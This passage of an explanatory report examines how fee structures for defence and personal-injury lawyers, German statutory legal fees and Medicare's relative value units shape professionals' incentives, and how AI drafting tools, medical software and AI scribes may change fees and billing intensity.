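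The county might pay a flat $500 for a guilty plea, which covers two and a half hours at the $200 an hour that a typical local defence lawyer charged. A private client facing a minor drug charge might pay $1,000 to $4,000, enough for 5 to 20 hours. That is usually a flat fee too, so flat fees don't inevitably lead to neglect. The private fee is larger, and a lawyer with a bad reputation will lose paying clients.

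The county's fees also depended on how a case ended. Until 2009, a lawyer could take a flat fee for a guilty plea, but to be paid for a dismissal he had to document his hours and have a judge approve them. Results improved slightly after the county began offering a flat fee for dismissals too, although Agan and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

Two states changed how they paid lawyers but kept the amount roughly the same. In November 2012, South Carolina stopped paying private defence lawyers by the hour and began paying them $900 a case, about $100 more than the average case had cost before. Schwall's *More Bang for Your Buck* found that lawyers who worked under both systems reported 17.2 hours per case before the change and 8.5 after it. They may have exaggerated their hours when the state paid by the hour, but time in court, which is harder to exaggerate, also fell, by 39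 per cent.

*A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense* (Schwall, 2017) found no statistically significant change in convictions or sentences after lawyers' hours fell by half. However, the court records it used didn't show which private lawyers were working for the state and which for paying clients, so it could easily have missed an effect. South Carolina had also begun choosing its lawyers and could drop those who did poorly, which may have protected defendants.

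North Carolina's change had worse results. In 2017 it moved six counties to flat fees, based on the average hours for each type of case, and left the others on hourly pay. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) found that reported hours fell by only 11 per cent, but convictions rose by 11 per cent and incarceration sentences by 37 per cent. Cases closed 25 per cent sooner, and lawyers were 36 per cent more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the client.

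Lee's study is stronger because he could match each state-paid case to its result and compare the six counties with the rest. He also found no significant change in which lawyers took the work, so the same lawyers were apparently doing less for their clients. The two-task model predicts this when a fee rewards closing a case and nobody measures the quality of the defence. South Carolina's results suggest that a buyer who can stop hiring careless lawyers may avoid some of the damage.

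### Settling early for a third of the money

Contingent fees pay for about 96 per cent of personal injury litigation in the United States, according to *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, 2026). The lawyer usually takes about a third of the recovery. The lawyer also advances the expenses of the case and generally loses that money if the case fails, so the client gets a loan and a form of insurance along with the legal work.

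The lawyer and client both want a larger recovery, but the lawyer does all the extra work for a third of the extra money. Suppose an insurer offers $60,000, and 30 more hours of work would raise the offer to $78,000. The client would gain $12,000 and the lawyer $6,000, or $200 an hour. If the lawyer can earn $300 an hour on other cases, he does better to settle now, even though $9,000 worth of his time would have produced $18,000. He stops once an extra hour adds less than $900 to the settlement, although the two of them together would gain from any hour that added more than $300.

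Calandrillo (2024) gives an example in which a lawyer receives a third of whatever the client recovers, whether by settlement or at trial. A trial would cost the lawyer $15,000 and give the client a 60 per cent chance of winning $100,000. The client's expected share from a trial is $40,000, so she should refuse any settlement below $60,000. The lawyer's expected share is $20,000, or $5,000 after the cost of the trial, and he would get the same $5,000 from a $15,000 settlement. He therefore gains more from any settlement between $15,000 and $60,000 than from a trial, while the client gains less.

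That gap depends on the lawyer paying the $15,000 even if he wins. If the client repays it out of a winning award, as contingent-fee contracts commonly provide, the lawyer and client nearly agree. But the example also leaves out the value of the lawyer's time, which the last two rows of this table add at $300 an hour.

| Who bears the cost of a trial | Lowest offer the lawyer prefers to trial | Lowest offer the client prefers to trial |
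|---|---|---|
| Lawyer pays $15,000, win or lose | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Client repays the $15,000 after a win | $42,000 | $46,500 |
| The same, and the trial takes 60 hours of the lawyer's time | Any offer | $46,500 |
| The same, but the trial takes 30 hours | $15,000 | $46,500 |

*Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland), which covers 2004 to 2013, reports median expenses of only 3 per cent of the recovery, so the lawyer's time matters more than the expenses.

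The lawyer can't accept an offer without the client's consent, but she usually relies on him to tell her what the case is worth. She may also have good reasons to take less than the table suggests, such as unpaid medical bills or a dislike of risk. In the New York data, 84 per cent of cases settled, and the average recovery was almost the same in settled and litigated cases. This doesn't suggest that settling costs clients much, although the cases that go to trial probably differ from those that settle.

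### Which claims lawyers accept

Lawyers who earn nothing from a lost case have a strong reason to turn down weak ones, unlike lawyers who are paid by the hour whether they win or lose. In *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, Helland and Tabarrok (2003) tested whether this difference affects the quality of lawsuits. They compared American states in 1992 and followed medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited contingent fees.

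Tabarrok (2005), in *Give the Lawyer his Cut*, summarises their findings. In states that restricted contingent fees, plaintiffs dropped 18 per cent of cases before trial without a settlement, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. Malpractice cases took 22 per cent longer to settle in states with restrictions, and in Florida settlement times rose by 13 per cent in the 300 days after the new limits.

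The difference in dropped cases is large, and it fits the idea that lawyers on contingent fees filter out weak claims before filing. This explanation assumes that limits on contingent fees push lawyers towards hourly billing. Tabarrok (2005), in *More on Contingent Fees*, considers that basic economics but acknowledges that critics dispute it. A lawyer whose share has shrunk might instead stay on a contingent fee and abandon more cases halfway through. The faster settlements are harder to interpret, because lawyers who settle for too little would also settle quickly.

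Lawyers also turn away good claims that would take too much work. Suppose a claim has a 60 per cent chance of winning $30,000. A one-third fee is then worth $6,000 to the lawyer on average, which covers 20 hours of work at $300 an hour. If the claim needs 50 hours, he will refuse it, however badly the client was hurt. This practice, called case selection, seems to have increased. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite a recent survey in which lawyers turned away 53 per cent of the injured people who contacted them, up from 22 per cent in the late 1980s. Capping the lawyer's share makes more claims unprofitable, which is one reason Engstrom and Holland-Stergar oppose caps.

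### Germany's fees by the amount in dispute

German law sets a default fee for civil cases that doesn't depend on the lawyer's hours or on whether he wins. A table converts the amount in dispute into a base fee, and the lawyer earns a multiple of it for each stage of the case. In an ordinary first-instance lawsuit, he gets 1.3 times the base fee for conducting the case and 1.2 times for the hearing. If the base fee were €1,000, he would earn €2,500. Settling the lawsuit would add another 1.0 times the base fee, bringing the total to €3,500. Appointed lawyers in Philadelphia, by contrast, got extra money for going to trial.

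The loser normally pays the winner's statutory fees, so both sides can estimate the cost of losing before they start. The rule also discourages inflated claims, because a client who sues for €100,000 and wins €20,000 has to bear most of the costs. German lawyers may agree on higher fees, and business clients often pay by the hour, but the law allows contingent fees only in limited circumstances. Many Germans instead buy insurance against legal costs, which, as Engstrom and Holland-Stergar note, fills much of the role of contingent fees in America.

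A lawyer on statutory fees earns nothing extra for padding his hours or for making a better argument. The base fee rises with the amount in dispute, so a complicated dispute over €1,000 pays badly. AI would make more of these small cases worth taking. It wouldn't lower the fees, though, so lawyers would keep the savings until parliament revised the fee table.

### What changes when the work gets cheaper

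The studies of criminal defence all date from a time when an extra hour of work for a client took an hour of the lawyer's own time. AI weakens that reason for skimping. A lawyer on a $900 flat fee might not spend five hours on a motion to exclude evidence from an illegal search, since it would earn him nothing extra. He is more likely to file it if AI reads the police records and drafts the motion, and he needs only an hour to check it.

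But faster drafting can also give a lawyer on a flat fee more reason to rush the work that still takes his own time, such as checking a draft, questioning a client about his alibi and advising him whether to plead guilty. South Carolina's lawyers earned about $106 an hour on a $900 case that took 8.5 hours. If AI halved the time, a lawyer with plenty of cases available could earn about $212 an hour by taking twice as many. Spending an extra hour with one client would then cost him $212 in other fees instead of $106. The results in Philadelphia and North Carolina suggest that advice about pleas matters a great deal to defendants. A limit on the number of cases each lawyer may take would help, because a lawyer who had reached it could not use the time he saved by rushing to take more cases. Philadelphia had no such limit for its appointed lawyers.

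Paying lawyers per task would be risky. Before legal AI, Schwall pointed out that a lawyer paid per motion could file a generic one after twenty minutes' work. A language model can now produce one almost for free. Schwall suggested paying a small fee for filing and a larger one if the motion succeeds. That still makes sense, as long as the filing fee is low enough to make hopeless motions unprofitable.

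With contingent fees, faster work should make lawyers hold out for better settlements and accept more claims. The claim that needed 50 hours becomes worth taking if AI cuts the work to 20. The conflict over settlement would shrink but not disappear. In the table, a lawyer who faces 60 hours of trial work prefers any offer, however low, to a trial. If that time is halved, he would turn down the lowest offers but still settle for $15,000 when his client should hold out for $46,500.

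Clients whose claims lawyers already accept may see little of the saving. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar found that lawyers had repeatedly cut their costs, for instance in asbestos litigation, and apparently kept the savings while still charging about a third of what clients recovered. Only 4.4 per cent of the 500 personal injury lawyers' websites they examined gave any information about the usual fee, so clients could hardly shop around. The lawyers don't seem to have got rich from this, since on average they earn little more than lawyers who bill by the hour, and they spend heavily on advertising to compete for the most profitable cases.

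## Medicare's relative value units

A surgeon who operates on a Medicare patient receives the same fee whether the operation takes forty minutes or ninety. Medicare sets a price for each piece of work, much as South Carolina does for defence lawyers, but it bases that price on an estimate of the effort the work usually takes. If AI halves the time, the bill from a lawyer who charges by the hour falls at once, while the surgeon's fee stays the same until someone changes the estimate.

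The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, publishes these prices each year in the physician fee schedule. For 2026 it cut thousands of the estimates at once, assuming that doctors had become more efficient. It is also trying to decide what to pay when software does the work and there is no doctor's time to estimate.

### How Medicare prices a service

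CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the method, which Medicare has used since 1992. Each service has three relative value units (RVUs). The work RVU covers the clinician's time and the intensity of the work, meaning the skill, mental effort and stress involved. The practice expense RVU covers staff, rent, equipment and supplies, and the malpractice RVU covers insurance against patients' claims. CMS multiplies each one by an index of local costs, adds up the results and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

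payment = (work RVU × local work index + practice expense RVU × local expense index + malpractice RVU × local malpractice index) × conversion factor

Suppose a minor procedure in a doctor's office had a work RVU of 4.00, a practice expense RVU of 3.00 and a malpractice RVU of 0.40 in 2025. These values are invented, but the conversion factors in the table are real. Where local costs match the national average, all three indices equal 1 and the total is 7.40. In 2026 CMS cut the work RVUs of most procedures by 2.5 per cent, which lowers this procedure's work RVU to 3.90 and its total to 7.30. The table's last row shows a service that started with the same values but was exempt from the cut.

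| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion factor | $32.35 | $33.40 | $32.63 |
| Procedure, total RVUs | 7.40 | 7.30 | 7.30 |
| Procedure, Medicare's rate | $239 | $244 | $238 |
| Exempt service, Medicare's rate | $239 | $247 | $241 |

In an expensive city with indices of 1.05 for work, 1.20 for practice expense and 0.80 for malpractice, the procedure's 2027 rate would be $262. Doing it in a hospital would lower the doctor's own rate, because the hospital would bear most of the practice expenses and receive a separate payment for them.

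Since 2026 the law has required two conversion factors. Doctors in certain payment schemes that hold them accountable for quality and cost get the higher one. Blake (2026), in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, reports that the higher factor will fall from $33.57 to $32.95 in 2027, and the lower one will fall by 2.31 per cent, from $33.40 to $32.63. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of the cut to the end of a 2.5 per cent increase that Congress granted for 2026 only.

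CMS also has to adjust the conversion factor so that changes to RVUs leave total spending roughly the same. In July it expected this adjustment to raise the factor by 0.53 per cent in 2027. The final figures imply that the adjustment lowered it by about 0.1 per cent instead. *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027* (Halleman, 2026) notes that the cuts are steeper than CMS first proposed, and the change in the adjustment explains why.

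Part of the reason is probably that CMS scaled back another planned cut. When a doctor sees a patient and does a procedure on the same day, Medicare pays for some of the same work twice, because CMS valued each service as if it were done alone. CMS proposed to halve the payment for the cheaper service. The final rule cuts it by only 20 per cent, and only when the procedure is minor. For a $90 visit with a $150 procedure, the doctor will receive $222 instead of $240, compared with $195 under the proposal. The smaller saving left less money to spread over other services.

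### Where the work values come from

Before 1992, Medicare based its payments on what doctors customarily charged. In the 1980s William Hsiao, an economist at Harvard, led a large study to find out how much work each service took. His team asked doctors to compare each service in their specialty with a familiar one, such as a simple hernia repair for general surgeons. An operation that seemed to take twice as much work got twice the value. The team then linked the scales by finding services in different specialties that took about the same amount of work. Congress adopted the approach in 1989.

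Medicine has changed since then, and a committee run by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' association, recommends values for new services and changes to old ones. Specialty societies survey their own members about how long a typical case takes and how demanding it is. The committee reviews the answers and recommends a work RVU, which CMS has usually accepted.

The doctors who answer the surveys know that a longer time means a higher fee. CMS also complains that response rates are low and that the surveys differ greatly from measured data where such data exist. Even an honest answer goes out of date, because surgeons are often slow at a new operation while they are learning it and may do it much faster a few years later. A specialty has good reason to ask for a new survey when its work has become slower, but little reason when it has become quicker, so the uncorrected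 errors tend to be overestimates.

A surgeon's Medicare fee often includes follow-up visits in the 10 or 90 days after the operation. According to CMS, several years of data show that these visits "are not occurring", yet Medicare still pays for them. In July CMS proposed to pause the data collection and asked how it should correct the fees.

The practice expense values are also old, because they rest partly on surveys of what practices in each specialty spent per hour in 2007 or earlier. The AMA has gathered newer figures, but the American Society of Hematology notes that CMS chose not to use them for 2026. CMS wants cost data that it can audit and update routinely, and has begun to remove the step that keeps each specialty's total in line with the old surveys.

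Out-of-date times affect which services doctors prefer to provide. If the procedure with 4.00 work RVUs took an hour when the AMA's committee surveyed it and now takes forty minutes with AI planning software, the doctor earns 6.00 work RVUs an hour from it. An hour of conversation with patients still earns what it did before. The doctor therefore has a reason to recommend the procedure, like the expert in Erlei and Meub's example.

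### The 2026 efficiency adjustment

CMS responded to outdated times with a general cut, which it called the efficiency adjustment. In 2026 it lowered work RVUs by 2.5 per cent for most services that doctors do not bill by time, and shortened its estimates of how long the procedures themselves take by the same percentage. It did this without examining each service. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), CMS calculated the percentage by adding up the last five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, which measures what it costs to run a medical practice. That adjustment reflects productivity across the private economy, including factories and shops. CMS intends to make a new efficiency adjustment every three years.

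Holland & Knight also list the exemptions, which are time-based services (including office visits, care management and behavioural health), services on Medicare's telehealth list, and maternity care. In the final rule, CMS also exempted services new in 2026 and more time-based services, such as some drug administration and rehabilitation.

The exemption makes sense for psychotherapy, because a 45-minute session still takes 45 minutes. It makes less sense for office visits, since a doctor can choose the billing level either by his time or by the complexity of his decisions. If an AI scribe, a program that listens to the visit and writes the notes, saves him ten minutes on a visit that he bills by complexity, he gets the same fee for less work. (Scribes may also lead doctors to bill at higher levels.)

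CMS was trying to help primary care as well as correct the times. Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* quotes CMS's argument that Congress's Medicare advisers, government auditors and researchers "across the political spectrum" had found certain procedures overvalued and time-intensive care undervalued. The efficiency adjustment shifts money from the first group to the second. The American Society of Hematology reports that the 2026 changes to work RVUs raised the conversion factor by 0.49 per cent, which most benefits services exempt from the adjustment.

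Without those changes, Medicare would have paid about $246 in 2026 for each of the two services in the table. Instead, it paid $2 less for the procedure and $1 more for the exempt service. The 2.5 per cent cut in the work RVU lowered the procedure's fee by less than 1 per cent because work is only about half of the total and the higher conversion factor offset part of the cut.

Doctors' groups replied that an average for the whole economy doesn't show whether a particular operation has become more efficient. Surgeons pointed to a 2025 study of 1.7 million operations in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons*. It found that operating times had risen by about 3 per cent between 2019 and 2023, whereas CMS was assuming a gain in efficiency. The researchers were mostly surgeons, who have a stake in the answer, but they used clinical records rather than recollection. McDermott+'s *CY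 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Takeaways* reports that CMS largely kept to its proposals despite the objections.

The study is good evidence against the claim that surgery has recently sped up, but weaker evidence that the fees were right to begin with. For example, if the committee's survey put an operation at 100 minutes but it took 75 in 2019 and 77 in 2023, surgeons would have become slower and Medicare would still be overpaying them. The study also covers only surgery, while some of the largest time savings from AI may come in other work, such as reading scans.

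A uniform cut will work badly because AI saves much more time on some services than on others. Suppose AI reduces the time needed to read one type of scan by 30 per cent and does nothing for hip replacements. Both still lose 2.5 per cent of their work RVUs. If CMS repeated the cut in 2029, 2032 and 2035, both would end up about 10 per cent below their 2025 values, leaving the scan overpriced and the hip replacement underpriced.

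CMS could instead reprice each service separately using times from operating-room logs and imaging software, which would be more accurate at first. But once the logs determined the fees, doctors would have a reason to keep the recorded times long, just as Soviet factory managers avoided beating the plan by too much. Doctors would also have less reason to buy a tool that saves time if they expected Medicare to cut the fee for every minute saved. Slow revaluation at least lets them profit from the saved time for a few years, although at the expense of patients and taxpayers.

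### Doctors paid by the work RVU

The cut affects many employed doctors more than the change in Medicare's rates suggests, because hospitals and medical groups often pay a doctor a dollar amount for each work RVU he produces, whichever insurer the patient has. A surgeon who produces 8,000 work RVUs a year at $55 each earns $440,000. If the efficiency adjustment applies to everything he does, the same operations now count as 7,800, and he earns $429,000.

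His employer kept more of Medicare's payment for the procedure in the table. Medicare's rate rose from $239 to $244 in 2026, while the surgeon's credit fell from 4.00 to 3.90 work RVUs and his pay from $220 to $214.50. That left the employer about $29 for its other costs, up from $19. It could restore his income by paying $56.41 per work RVU or by continuing to use the 2025 values. Without such a change in his contract, his pay falls even though Medicare's higher conversion factor more than offset the cut in work RVUs that year.

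This pay scheme also affects which AI tools doctors want. A tool that helps them finish more procedures in a day raises their pay, so they have more reason to use it than a law firm associate with an hours target does. A tool that does the job without them lowers their pay, because it produces no work RVUs.

### Why the formula cannot price AI that does the work

When software makes a diagnosis by itself, the clinician spends no time on it, so the work RVU is zero. That leaves practice expense, which CMS calculates from direct costs, such as supplies and an assistant's time, plus a share of overhead. CMS allocates overhead partly according to the service's work RVU and direct costs, and has traditionally treated most software as overhead. So as software takes over more of a task from a doctor and their staff, Medicare pays less, because the formula removes their time and much of the overhead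 from the price.

A price based only on the small cost of each additional use would not cover developing the software, testing it on patients and keeping it up to date. Suppose that work costs a company $2 million a year, and each use adds 50 cents. With 10,000 patients a year the cost per patient is $200.50, and with 200,000 it is $10.50. CMS cannot base a fee on the cost per use without knowing how many people will use the software, which depends on the fee. If CMS pays $50 per use, the company loses about $1.5 million at the lower volume and makes nearly $8 million at the higher one. That fee also gives the company a strong incentive to have the software used on patients who don't need it.

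CMS has had the same problem with inpatient payments. Medicare temporarily pays hospitals extra for some new technologies, based on what they cost per case. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, CMS asked how to calculate that cost for software that hospitals buy by subscription, and whether to recalculate it each year using the latest subscriber numbers. Recalculating would stop Medicare from overpaying for a popular product, but would also cut the payment whenever the product succeeded.

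Payment rules influence which AI hospitals buy. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which found that health systems were putting administrative AI first because its financial benefits were more reliable. Automating billing saves a hospital money whatever Medicare decides, but the hospital may get no extra payment for using software that detects disease.

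### Billing codes for medical AI

Before Medicare can pay separately for a service, the service needs a billing code. The AMA maintains the main set of codes, and Twenter (2026), in *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*, reports that 10 of the new ones are for AI. The AMA's guidance sorts medical AI by how much of the doctor's job the software does:

- Assistive software detects something that may matter, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a scan. It draws no conclusion, and the doctor still reads the whole scan.
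- Augmentative software analyses or measures, for example by calculating how far an artery has narrowed. The doctor interprets the figure and decides what it means.
- Autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. The AMA divides this category further, according to whether the software only suggests what to do next or starts doing it unless a doctor intervenes.

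The first two categories fit the RVU system fairly well because a doctor is still working. If augmentative software saves the doctor time, the work RVU becomes outdated in the usual way. Autonomous software fits less well because there is no doctor's work on which to base a work RVU.

The best-known autonomous service is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. An assistant in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the disease is present. The AMA introduced code 92229 for this service in 2021. A neighbouring code covers similar photographs when a doctor elsewhere reads them. The doctor's version has a work RVU and the software's version has none, although both check for the same disease. Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price of the software's version. It later set a national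 price using the value of an existing service that also involves no doctor's work.

Copying the price of a similar service can work for one simple test, but it is harder for dozens of products that have no close equivalent. The copied price also doesn't reflect what the software cost to develop or how much sight it saves.

### Software as a Medical Service

Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments under a different system, where CMS has gone further in treating software as a separate service. Medicare groups outpatient services of similar cost and pays hospitals a rate for each service based on its group. CMS estimates the costs from hospitals' bills and accounts. A hospital's cost for software is mostly the licence fee, so the estimate largely reflects the seller's price. A seller can therefore raise Medicare's future rate by raising its price, provided that hospitals keep buying.

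In its 2026 outpatient rule, CMS requested comments on how to pay for such software (HFMA, *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary*, 2025). In July 2026 it proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service", which Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026) describes as a payment framework for algorithm-driven services. According to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), CMS would put 36 billing codes in the category and mark them with a new label, O1, which entitles a hospital to a separate payment.

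Of the 36 codes, 21 already had separate payments in ordinary groups. CMS proposed to move those into groups for new technologies, at close to their 2026 rates. The new-technology groups are based on cost, so a service estimated to cost between $901 and $1,000 gets a payment near the middle of that range, whatever kind of service it is. Discoveries in Health Policy calls the arrangement "a structured holding pen" because CMS had not yet chosen a permanent method.

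The proposal would avoid the worst result of the RVU formula, since a hospital would get a separate payment even when no doctor did any work. But it would keep the 2026 rates, along with any flaws in them. A separate payment for each use would also still reward a hospital for running the software more often, especially if the hospital pays a flat annual licence fee, so that extra uses cost it nothing.

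CMS finalised the outpatient rule on 3 November, as Muoio (2026) reported. According to Bettelheim, Medicare has now recognised software as a medical service for payment purposes, but officials are still working out what some AI services are worth and are asking the industry for advice. The rule therefore leaves open how to set a lasting price for software.

### The roadmap for paying for medical AI

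CMS published a more ambitious plan the same month, an eight-page roadmap for "accelerating safe and reliable" AI in health care. Bettelheim reports that it proposes outcome payments for AI that helps manage chronic disease, prevent illness, screen patients or coach them on their habits. CMS would also work with states to test new ways of paying in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The agency doesn't intend to require anyone to use AI. It would start with lower-risk uses and give the software more autonomy if the evidence supported it.

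The roadmap's test for safety and effectiveness is "better than today". CMS acknowledges that AI makes things up, can be biased and creates privacy and security risks, but wants people to weigh these problems against the delays and avoidable errors in existing care. This comparison is sensible if CMS makes it separately for each use. Eye-screening software that misses some cases may greatly improve care for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, but worsen it for those who already see a specialist every year.

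If Medicare paid for outcomes, CMS would not have to estimate the cost of each use, since a company that controlled a patient's blood pressure would earn the same fee whether it used software, nurses or both. Paying for outcomes would not address the thousands of services that doctors still perform with AI's help. Bettelheim warns that Medicare could pay rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. For now the roadmap relies mainly on ACCESS, a Medicare pilot that pays digital health companies for some kinds of chronic care. The administration wants to extend it to primary care.

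## AI note-taking and higher medical bills

When CMS cut the work values of most procedures in 2026, it exempted office visits, where many doctors now use an AI scribe. The scribe saves the doctor some typing, but it can also raise his fee. It tends to write a fuller note than he would, and insurers pay more for a visit if the note describes more complex work.

Hospitals use similar software to find billable diagnoses in patients' records. Insurers complain that this has added hundreds of millions of dollars to their costs. Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker and that their records used to leave too much out.

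### How a conversation becomes a bill

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the healthcare data company Trilliant Health, describes how an AI scribe works. The software picks out the medically relevant parts of the conversation, such as symptoms, diagnoses and medications, and arranges them into a note in the patient's electronic record. Some products then suggest a billing code based on the note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it and remains responsible for any errors.

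Office visits for existing patients have five billing levels. A doctor who bills by time must spend a total of at least 20 minutes on the patient that day for level 3 and 30 minutes for level 4. If he bills by complexity, two of three things must reach the level he bills: the problems he deals with, the information he reviews and the risks of the treatment.

Suppose a doctor renews the prescriptions of a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, both stable. Two chronic conditions and a decision about prescription drugs justify billing level 4. If the doctor hurries and writes only about the diabetes, the note supports only level 3, and he loses money he has earned. A scribe would include the blood pressure. But if the patient only mentioned his blood pressure and the doctor did nothing about it, a scribe might still produce much the same note, and billing level 4 would then be overcharging.

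Trilliant Health puts the price difference between neighbouring billing levels at roughly $10 to $40. A doctor who sees 60 patients a week and bills six of them one level higher, for $30 more each, brings in an extra $180 a week, or about $8,600 over a 48-week year.

For visits billed by time, a scribe can lower the bill, because the total includes time spent writing the note. A 22-minute conversation followed by 10 minutes of typing qualifies for level 4. If the scribe cuts the typing to 3 minutes, the visit drops to level 3. The doctor can avoid the loss by billing for complexity instead, which the scribe's fuller note makes easier.

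### What happens when doctors adopt scribes

A Jay Holmgren and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, compared 698 of its doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. According to UCSF, adopters' weekly RVUs rose 5.8 per cent relative to the other doctors, and their visits rose 2.8 per cent. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the additional RVUs are worth about $3,044 a year per doctor.

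These figures imply that the average visit earned about 2.9 per cent more RVUs, so seeing more patients explains only about half of the increase. The rest could come from doctors doing more for each patient or billing the same work at a higher level, and Holmgren says this question is unresolved. The doctors also chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who already planned to see more patients may have been the keenest to use it.

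Insurers rejected the adopters' claims no more often than other doctors' claims. This is somewhat reassuring about the quality of the notes, but it is weak evidence that the bills were right. An insurer that checks a claim against a long, well-organised note will find the claim hard to reject, even if the note makes a simple visit look complicated.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* summarises a larger study, published in *JAMA* in 2026. The study followed more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes at five American hospitals and 6,770 colleagues who did not. Scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes a day, or 10 per cent, and total time in the electronic record by 13 minutes. Each user saw an average of half a patient more per week, which brought in another $167 a month.

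Averages may understate what scribes can do, since only 32 per cent of users turned them on for more than half of their visits. Those clinicians saved about three times as much documentation time, but they had chosen to use the scribe heavily, perhaps because they had more paperwork to begin with. The $167 also covers only income from additional patients, not any gain from billing visits at higher levels.

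With time savings this small, a hospital may depend on higher billing to recover the cost of the software. Some vendors advertise that their software increases billing. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, cite one that promises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician.

One health system came close to that figure, according to an October 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) puts the increase at $1,004 per provider per month. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) reports that after the health system introduced the scribe, level 5 visits rose by 5 per cent and level 4 visits with established patients by 7 per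 cent.

Higher billing levels alone probably don't explain that much money. Even if each visit billed one level higher brought in an extra $40, a doctor would have to move up 25 visits a month to earn another $1,000. For a doctor with 150 level 4 visits a month, a 7 per cent rise adds only about 10 visits. The rest of the money presumably came from additional patients or from private insurers that pay more than Medicare. A result from one system is also weak evidence of what a typical hospital would earn.

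PHTI has nevertheless become more critical of AI scribes. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), it described their financial impact as still unclear. By July 2026, it argued more broadly in *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) that paying for each visit and procedure was raising costs wherever providers adopted clinical AI.

### Six health systems before and after scribes

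Trilliant Health studied a longer period, using insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points, and at one system it reached 80 per cent. The share for established-patient visits rose by 7 to 12 points.

The study has no comparison group of systems without scribes, so it can't show that scribes caused the rise, much of which might have happened anyway. Trilliant Health's earlier research found that in doctors' offices generally, the share of visits billed at level 4 for established patients grew from 38.5 per cent in 2018 to 45.0 per cent in 2023. Most hospitals also adopted scribes near the end of the six years.

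The coding rules changed in 2021, in the middle of the period. The lowest code for new patients disappeared, and the billing level depended less heavily on how thoroughly the doctor had recorded the patient's history and examination. Trilliant Health dealt with the first change by grouping the old code with the other low levels. It acknowledged the second but did not adjust for it, although doctors could easily have started billing level 4 more often once they no longer had to document a full examination to justify it.

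A separate comparison of 2021 with 2024 avoids part of this problem, because both years fall under the new rules. High-level billing for established patients still rose in every category of diagnosis. It went from 63.1 to 72.6 per cent of visits for mental and behavioural disorders, and from 33.1 to 35.0 per cent for ear diseases. The increase therefore continued after the switch to the new rules, though doctors may have needed a few years to get used to them.

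Health systems that face the same prices and buy similar software can all gradually start using higher billing codes without coordinating and without anyone deciding to cheat. Trilliant Health is therefore too generous when it considers fraud unlikely because it would take some kind of conspiracy among software companies or unrelated health systems.

### The $942 million estimate

Medicare and private insurers usually pay a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, based on which group of similar diagnoses the stay falls into. Many groups have a higher-paying tier for patients who also have a complication or another illness, and a single secondary diagnosis can move a stay into that tier. Coding software searches doctors' notes and laboratory results for diagnoses that qualify.

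In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that together cover about a third of Americans, estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that secondary diagnoses accounted for about 70 per cent of this. BCBSA argues that sicker patients would have needed more treatment, but it found many more diagnoses of anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, without a matching increase in blood transfusions.

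The estimate builds on earlier work that Wennberg and colleagues set out in detail in March. They compared what Blue Cross plans spent on hospital stays with what the plans would have spent if the share of complex stays had not changed since 2022–23. On this basis, they attributed to coding about a fifth of the 9 per cent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. They also separated the hospitals with the fastest growth from the rest. The first row of the table singles out the 10 per cent of hospitals where complex coding grew most, and the other two rows single out those where anaemia coding in maternity care grew by more than 30 per cent.

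| Share of stays | Fast-growing hospitals, spring 2022 | Early 2025 | Other hospitals, spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stays, coded as complex | 46.8% | 59.8% | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Maternity stays, coded with anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Maternity stays, with a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

There is evidence for both sides. The fast-growing hospitals started below the others, as they would if they had been underbilling. But they kept rising after they caught up, and by 2025 they were diagnosing anaemia in one and a half times as many patients as the other hospitals, although their transfusion rate was almost the same.

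One Blue Cross plan went further and checked the medical charts. It chose a hospital system where the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anaemia had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent in two years. Fewer than 20 per cent of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of overbilling in the dispute, though it comes from one extreme example and the insurer's own obstetrician did the review.

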